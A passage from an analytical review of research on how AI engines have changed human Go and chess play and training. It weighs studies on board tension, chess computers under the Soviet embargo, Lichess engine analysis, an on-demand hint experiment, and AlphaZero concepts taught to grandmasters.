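Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves in professional games from 1980 to 2026. The total was fairly stable until 2007, began rising around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high since. Professionals after 2016 keep more of the board unsettled than their predecessors did, and almost as much as Leela Zero does.

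The early start is evidence against AI having caused the whole rise. Cerioli and colleagues note that programs such as Crazy Stone were improving at about that time. But professionals had little reason to imitate a program they could easily beat, and Choi and colleagues found no effect of the 2015 version of Crazy Stone on the quality of professionals' moves. The sample has only about 150 games for each four-year period, so changes in which players or tournaments it includes could also have affected the results. The main statistical test (p = 0.002) shows that tension rose between 1980 and 2026, but not that it rose faster after AlphaGo.

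High tension also does not necessarily indicate skill. Beginners' games have even more tension, because beginners start fights everywhere and leave weak groups behind, and it falls as amateurs improve. Cerioli and colleagues therefore argue that professionals did not just get better in the old way, which should have lowered the tension. They distinguish professionals' tension from beginners' by the distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones, and modern professionals are close to the engines on both measures.

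The paper's title says that AI teaches humans to "handle" complexity, which is more than the results show. Professionals make more mistakes as a balanced game goes on and fights accumulate, whereas engines' error rates seem to stay low. Players have learned to enter complicated positions, but they still handle them less well than engines do.

### The engine as teacher and examiner

All of these studies of quality and tension evaluate play using the kind of engine that players study with. If KataGo overrated a corner pattern by two points, a professional who copied the pattern would seem to improve by two points without winning any more games.

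This is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Engines beat every human, so their evaluations of moves must be largely right, and Shin and Choi got similar results with different engines. But KataGo and Leela Zero both learned by playing against themselves and may favor some of the same moves for that reason. The improvement is less than one percentage point per move, which is small enough for this to matter.

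The grades may also fit human players poorly. When KataGo gives a move a 52% chance of winning, that estimate depends on strong play afterward. A human who cannot find the right follow-up might do better with a simpler move that KataGo rates at 50%. Cerioli's finding about mistakes in complicated positions suggests this could happen quite often.

Results between humans cannot show whether players have improved, because if everyone improves equally, their win rates stay the same. Games against an engine of fixed strength would be a better test. Lantz's *go lives* describes a match in which Shin Jin-seo, the top human player, played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, roughly one extra move at the start. He lost the first game and won the next two. This suggests how far the best human is from an engine now, but there is no similar match from 2015 to compare it with. Researchers could repeat such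 matches every few years with the same version of KataGo and several players to measure improvement without relying on an engine's evaluation of individual moves.

### What professionals say about style and understanding

According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, written ten years after AlphaGo's victory, professionals now train with engines every day and copy the engines' suggested moves instead of developing their own style. Many players and fans find the openings repetitive, which is consistent with the records of corner patterns.

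Digital Watch also reports that Shin Jin-seo's moves match AI's choices more than 37% of the time. This need not come from copying, because good players often agree about the best move. Professionals in Shin and colleagues' data matched KataGo in about 40% of their first 60 moves, and many of those games took place decades before KataGo existed. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, if the 37% covers whole games.

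Professionals also study differently now. They used to replay a game together afterwards and discuss where it went wrong. In an interview quoted by Choi and colleagues, Shin Jin-seo said that this became "almost meaningless" once engines could show the exact chance of winning after each move. He called the engines' help to him limitless. But an engine gives only a number and a continuation, whereas a colleague who criticises a move usually has to give a reason. Players may therefore find their mistakes more reliably but hear fewer explanations of them.

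Graham's *Article*, a forum post, reproduces parts of a news piece on how AI is changing Go. In the news piece, Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind AI's moves. *The dual edges of AI* suggests that the best players converge most because they understand the new patterns best, which seems to conflict with Nam's view. But experts can often do things they cannot explain, and a player who chooses well on an unfamiliar board has learned something even if they can't explain it.

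The piece also describes a benefit for women in professional Go, who have long been at a disadvantage. Engines have given them much better training, and checking the leading men's games with an engine has shown them that these men make mistakes. Studying with an engine can therefore make players defer less to other people, even while they defer more to the engine.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that models can now justify their moves in English and suggests that this could speed up learning. These explanations would help players understand more only if the stated reasons are what make the moves good. A player who remembers a fluent but mistaken reason may apply it in positions where it leads to a bad move.

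Game records show which moves professionals chose, but not why. To test understanding, researchers could give professionals positions that look like a familiar pattern but differ in one detail that makes the usual move bad. A player who understood the pattern should notice the difference rather than play the usual move from memory. Researchers could also teach players a specific idea taken from an engine and test whether they can apply it in new positions, as others have done with chess grandmasters and AlphaZero.

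## What chess shows about learning from stronger programs

Chess has comparison groups that the records of professional Go lack. For about 12 years, Western players could buy chess computers while Soviet players could not. More recently, an online platform has recorded which games its users check with an engine, and researchers have set up training for club players and grandmasters.

### Chess computers in the West and the Soviet Union

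The first commercial chess computer, the Chess Challenger, went on sale in the West in 1977. A Western trade embargo made it almost impossible to import such devices into the Soviet Union, where players had no real access to them until about 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used this delay to estimate how the machines affected human play, with data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

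Western players might have improved after 1977 even without computers, through better books or coaching, so Gaessler and Piezunka subtracted the change among Soviet players over the same period. For example, if Western players had gained 30 rating points and Soviet players 19, the estimated effect of the computers would be 11 points. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In support of this assumption, Gaessler and Piezunka found no systematic gap in progress between the groups before 1977. A gap opened while only Western players had computers and closed after 1989.

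In their working paper, Gaessler and Piezunka put the average effect at about 11 Elo points (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 17). Elo is the standard rating in chess. It rises when a player wins and falls when they lose, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

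A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 11 points gives 51.6%, so the average gain was small.

However, the gain of about 11 points is an average over everyone who lived where chess computers were on sale, including people who never used one. A 1987 market survey estimated that about 1.5 million of West Germany's 9 million chess players owned one. Tournament players were probably keener than most, but if only half of them trained with a computer and the others gained nothing, the users would have gained about 22 points.

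Like win rates in Go, ratings don't show improvement shared by players who mostly face each other. Games between Western and Soviet players avoid this problem. In those games, access to chess computers raised the chance of winning by 6 percentage points, several times the effect of an 11-point rating lead. However, players who travelled to international tournaments may not have been typical.

Gaessler and Piezunka also used Stockfish, a modern engine, to grade 21 million moves. Players with access to computers made moves that were slightly closer in quality to the best available move, on average, but the difference could be due to chance. It was larger, and statistically significant, when they played White. That fits the fact that early machines always opened the same way as White, so people got more varied practice when they played White against them. But the difference between the results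 for White and Black could also be due to chance.

The catch-up after 1989 is hard to attribute to computers alone, because the Iron Curtain collapsed and Soviet players gained easier access to foreign opponents and books at about the same time as they gained computers. A comparison of players within the same region and year is more convincing. Early computers played like amateurs at best, while later ones reached grandmaster level. Gaessler and Piezunka found that the benefit was concentrated among players who were weaker than the best computer on sale that year. The effect shrank when they repeated the analysis as if the computers had been 250 or 500 points stronger. One would not expect travel and books to help only players below a threshold that rose as computers improved.

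### A sparring partner that rarely slips

Weaker players gained most because the early machines could beat them. This seems to have slowed the growth of rating inequality in Western chess. Between 1980 and 1988, the standard deviation of ratings grew by 7 points in Western Europe and by 15 in the Soviet Union.

Players with few human opponents also gained more from computers. The benefit was about 25% smaller in countries with one standard deviation more chess events per player. Players who owned or could buy a stronger computer also entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because they no longer needed tournaments for practice.

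Computers were imperfect substitutes for human training partners. Gaessler and Piezunka studied blunders, very bad moves people make when they are tired or distracted. An opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by about 32 percentage points for players without access to computers and about 30 for players with it. They conclude that people who trained with machines had less practice at exploiting human mistakes.

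The difference is small and may have another explanation. Players with access to computers already won more of the games in which the opponent did not blunder, so a blunder had less room to raise their win rate. Even in games with a blunder, they were about 5 points more likely to win than players without access. If training with machines did weaken this one skill, it still improved their play overall.

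### Players who choose when to consult an engine

Gaessler and Piezunka knew where players lived but not who used a computer. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, observed use more directly. They studied about 52,000 players on Lichess, a free chess site where anyone can have Stockfish analyse a finished game. Stockfish grades every move and shows the best one. The site displays whether someone has analysed a game but not who, so the researchers used games against bots, in which the human player almost certainly requested the analysis.

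Players asked for an analysis after about 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses. Although they lost 57% of their games, roughly six in ten analyses were of games they had not lost. The 2024 abstract calls this habit harmful because analysing failures improved later play and analysing successes made it worse.

A later version of the paper, *Who Benefits from AI?*, withdraws much of that claim. It reports the same pattern, but the effects disappear when Riedl and Bogert correct for differences between players who ask for an analysis and those who don't. Someone who uses an engine to review a painful defeat is probably also doing puzzles and reading about openings, and might have improved just as much without the engine.

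The effects were small even before this correction. Riedl and Bogert scored the accuracy of play in each game from 0 to 100, with an average of 88 and a standard deviation of 6.5. Each analysed loss was associated with a 0.05-point rise in later accuracy, and each analysed win with a fall of the same size. Ten analysed losses would therefore correspond to a rise of only half a point.

The correction is also open to doubt. It requires a variable that affects how much people use the engine but is otherwise unrelated to how well they play. Riedl and Bogert used whether a player had ever tried the analysis before and how many games other people analysed on the same day. The second is plausible, but the first may not be, because players may first try the analysis when they start to take chess seriously, which would also improve their play. The study therefore does not prove that engine feedback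 is useless, but it does mean that the 2024 abstract should not be cited as proof that feedback on failures works.

The claim about the skill gap has a similar weakness. Stronger players were more willing to analyse their losses, with 23% higher odds of doing so for each standard deviation in rating. They also seemed to learn more from each analysis, with accuracy rising by 0.037 points for players above the median rating and 0.021 for those below it. But Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that these two accuracy figures are not corrected for motivation. If analysis has no effect on the average player, as their corrected results suggest, the difference may just mean that motivated strong players improve faster than motivated weak ones. Either way, free access to an excellent engine did not by itself help weaker players catch up.

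This looks like the opposite of what happened in the 1980s, when weaker players gained more, but the two kinds of help require different things of players. A chess computer replies to every move, so a player who leaves a knight undefended loses it on the next turn. An analysis helps only players who ask for it, look at the right game and work out why the engine rated another move higher.

### Variety of openings

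Riedl and Bogert also asked whether engine feedback makes people play more alike. They measured the daily variety of openings on Lichess in the 15 days before and after each of 42 updates to the site. They compared the 24 updates whose release notes contained the word "analysis" with the other 18. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after the analysis updates (p = 0.043) and rose by 0.19 after the others. It hardly changed around 100 randomly chosen dates.

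Riedl and Bogert regard this as evidence that engine feedback causes the loss of variety. Corner patterns in professional Go also became less varied, but the chess evidence is weaker than it looks. The 42 updates came within about two and a half years, or one every three weeks on average, so many of the 30-day windows must include more than one. A mention of "analysis" in the release notes also doesn't show that the update made people use the engine more, since it might refer to a new button or a bug fix.

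Data on individual players provide some further support. Players who had requested more engine analyses were more likely to repeat an opening from their last five games, and this tendency was stronger among better players. As with learning, though, players who choose to analyse their games may differ from others in ways unrelated to the engine. For example, serious players may request more analyses, and they often settle on a few openings to learn them well.

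### A chess club with a button for the best move

Players who choose to use an engine may differ from those who don't, and random assignment avoids this problem. Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani used it in a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess-club students, reported in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all the students had their usual lessons with a coach and also trained on an app, where they played against an engine set to their level.

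When a student reached a position with one clearly best move, the app alerted them that such a move existed but didn't reveal it. If the student then chose the right move, the app confirmed it. If not, the app revealed the best move and explained why it mattered. Half of the students had only these automatic tips. The other half also had a button they could press whenever they wanted to see the best move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

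Both groups in this comparison got guidance from the system, and the group that could also ask for help when it chose had more help in total. Press reports can give the wrong impression, as when PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help* describes one group as getting guidance and the other as asking for help.

Students with only the automatic tips improved by 64%, and those who also had the button improved by 30%. If these percentages are relative to the starting score, a student who began with 40 points out of 100 would have reached about 66 without the button and 52 with it. The experiment shows that the button reduced learning. But there was no group without the app, so it cannot show how much of either gain came from the app rather than the coaches or three months of practice, or whether students with the button learned less than they would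 have with no AI at all.

The researchers found that the loss was concentrated where students asked for help with problems that were hard but within their reach. This makes sense, because a student loses almost nothing by pressing the button on a position she would have solved in seconds or could not have solved in an hour. She loses more when she would have found the move after five minutes of thought. The researchers call the range of hard but solvable problems the "zone of proximal development", a term from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Glessmer (2026), who writes a blog on teaching, objects that Vygotsky meant what a learner can do with guidance from an adult or an abler peer, and that the social side is essential to his idea. Her objection concerns the name and does not affect the result.

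Students chose when to press the button, so the evidence about which requests did harm is weaker than the comparison between the groups. A student might ask for help with a manageable problem on a day when she was tired and would have learned little anyway.

Students with the button also played fewer training games and reported feeling less accomplished, so some of the gap in learning may come from practicing less rather than from learning less from each game. Testing the same button with a fixed number of games would help separate these causes. If students with the button still learned much less, the main cause would be the lost effort on each problem. If the gap nearly vanished, the main cause would be that the button made training less rewarding, so students practiced less.

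According to INSEAD Knowledge, where the researchers describe their results, students with the button were fully aware that they relied on it too much, yet they used it more and more over time. This suggests that a warning may not be enough to prevent overreliance, even for students like the Turkish pupils who copied answers from GPT Base and had not noticed that they were learning less. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* adds that skill and motivation influenced how far students overrelied on the AI. The group as a whole still learned less than half as much.

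### AlphaZero's ideas and four grandmasters

The best grandmasters have few human teachers who are stronger than they are. They can learn from engines, but an engine shows them moves, not the ideas behind them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

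They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another to help with a task. Inside AlphaZero's neural network, a position becomes a long list of numbers (16,384 of them at the stage the researchers mainly used). They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that each position can be scored for how strongly it contains the concept. Their method has five steps:

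1. They took positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The stronger version had presumably learned something there that the weaker one had not.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction that separated them.
3. They tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples and apply it to new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
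4. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because these concepts were not specific enough to AlphaZero's games as opposed to human ones. Of every 10,000 candidates, about 175 would survive both filters.
5. They chose positions that illustrated the surviving concepts well and turned them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the answer.

For the second step, let *z*⁺ be the list of numbers for a position on the preferred line, *z*⁻ the list for the matching position on a worse line and *v* the direction. Schut and colleagues look for

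the smallest ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step of the two lines

Here ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. Suppose each position were described by only two numbers, with positions (4, 1) and (5, 3) in the preferred line and (2, 1) and (3, 3) in the worse line. The direction (1, 0) gives the preferred line scores of 4 and 5 and the worse line scores of 2 and 3. It gives the second number no weight, because that number is 1 and then 3 in both lines. For some concepts the inequality is reversed, because AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something.

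One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to attack, and retreated to the natural square after a black pawn advanced to drive it away. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakens the black king's position. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster could explain in their own words why the detour was clever.

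Schut and colleagues concede that human players already provoke pawns in this way, but they think the queen sacrifice that the weakness makes possible several moves later is new. The fourth step can't establish whether an idea is new to grandmasters, because it compares AlphaZero's games only with a sample of human games. A familiar idea that rarely appears in games might pass as new.

### The grandmasters' scores

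The four grandmasters were among the strongest in the world, three with ratings of 2700 to 2800 and one slightly lower. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, without any explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The puzzle counts below are calculated from the percentages and totals that Schut and colleagues give.

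| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | +6 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But much of the gain came from the first grandmaster, who started at zero. Without that player, the total rises from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40, which could easily be due to chance.

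A bigger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between. Any improvement could have come from an easier second set or from warming up. The players may also have learned to expect surprising answers rather than learned the concepts. After a dozen such answers, a grandmaster might reject the first natural move that comes to mind.

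Schut and colleagues dealt with this problem when the student was a computer. They trained some copies of an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of a concept and others on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the copies trained on the examples learned the concept faster. The same comparison would work with people. Half of the grandmasters could study lines that illustrate the concept, and the other half could study equally surprising lines that do not.

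The scores might also understate what the players learned. In the last phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as wrong. They may have learned the idea but not yet trusted it, though a grandmaster who lists several promising moves will sometimes include the right one by luck.

The training did not work for every concept. One concept involved giving up material to gain space. Before the training, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle for this concept, but afterwards he or she rejected a pawn advance based on the same idea because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that strong players use rules of thumb that AlphaZero never learned, such as getting the king to safety early. Four examples may be too few to change habits that a player has relied on to win thousands of games.

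### When a stronger program teaches

The best-supported condition is that the learner attempts the problem before seeing the answer. In the chess-club experiment, students were randomly assigned either to always choose a move first or to be allowed to skip the attempt. Those who always had to choose learned more than twice as much. Attempting an answer seems to matter more than waiting for one. Fischer's economics students had to read alone for ten minutes before they could question a tutor, and this did not improve their results, perhaps because nothing required them to try to answer anything during that time.

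There is less evidence that the program has to correct the learner's errors for the learner to improve. The idea is reasonable, since a player who finds the best move alone has little to learn from seeing it confirmed. But the club app corrected missed moves for everyone, so the experiment did not test whether the corrections helped. On Lichess, the advantage of analysing losses disappeared after adjustment for motivation. A fairly cheap trial could settle this by randomly choosing which of a player's games the engine analyses.

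How much skill the learner needs probably depends on what the program provides. Playing against a program requires little interpretation, which may be why weaker players gained most from chess computers. Learning from an engine's preferred line requires much more. The grandmaster could work out the reason for AlphaZero's bishop detour, but a beginner would notice only that the bishop moved twice. Schut and colleagues taught only grandmasters, however, so they could not show that weaker players would have failed. A written explanation like those in the club app might make up for some of the missing skill. Researchers could test this by giving players of different strengths the same AlphaZero lines, with an explanation for half of them, and setting new puzzles a month later.
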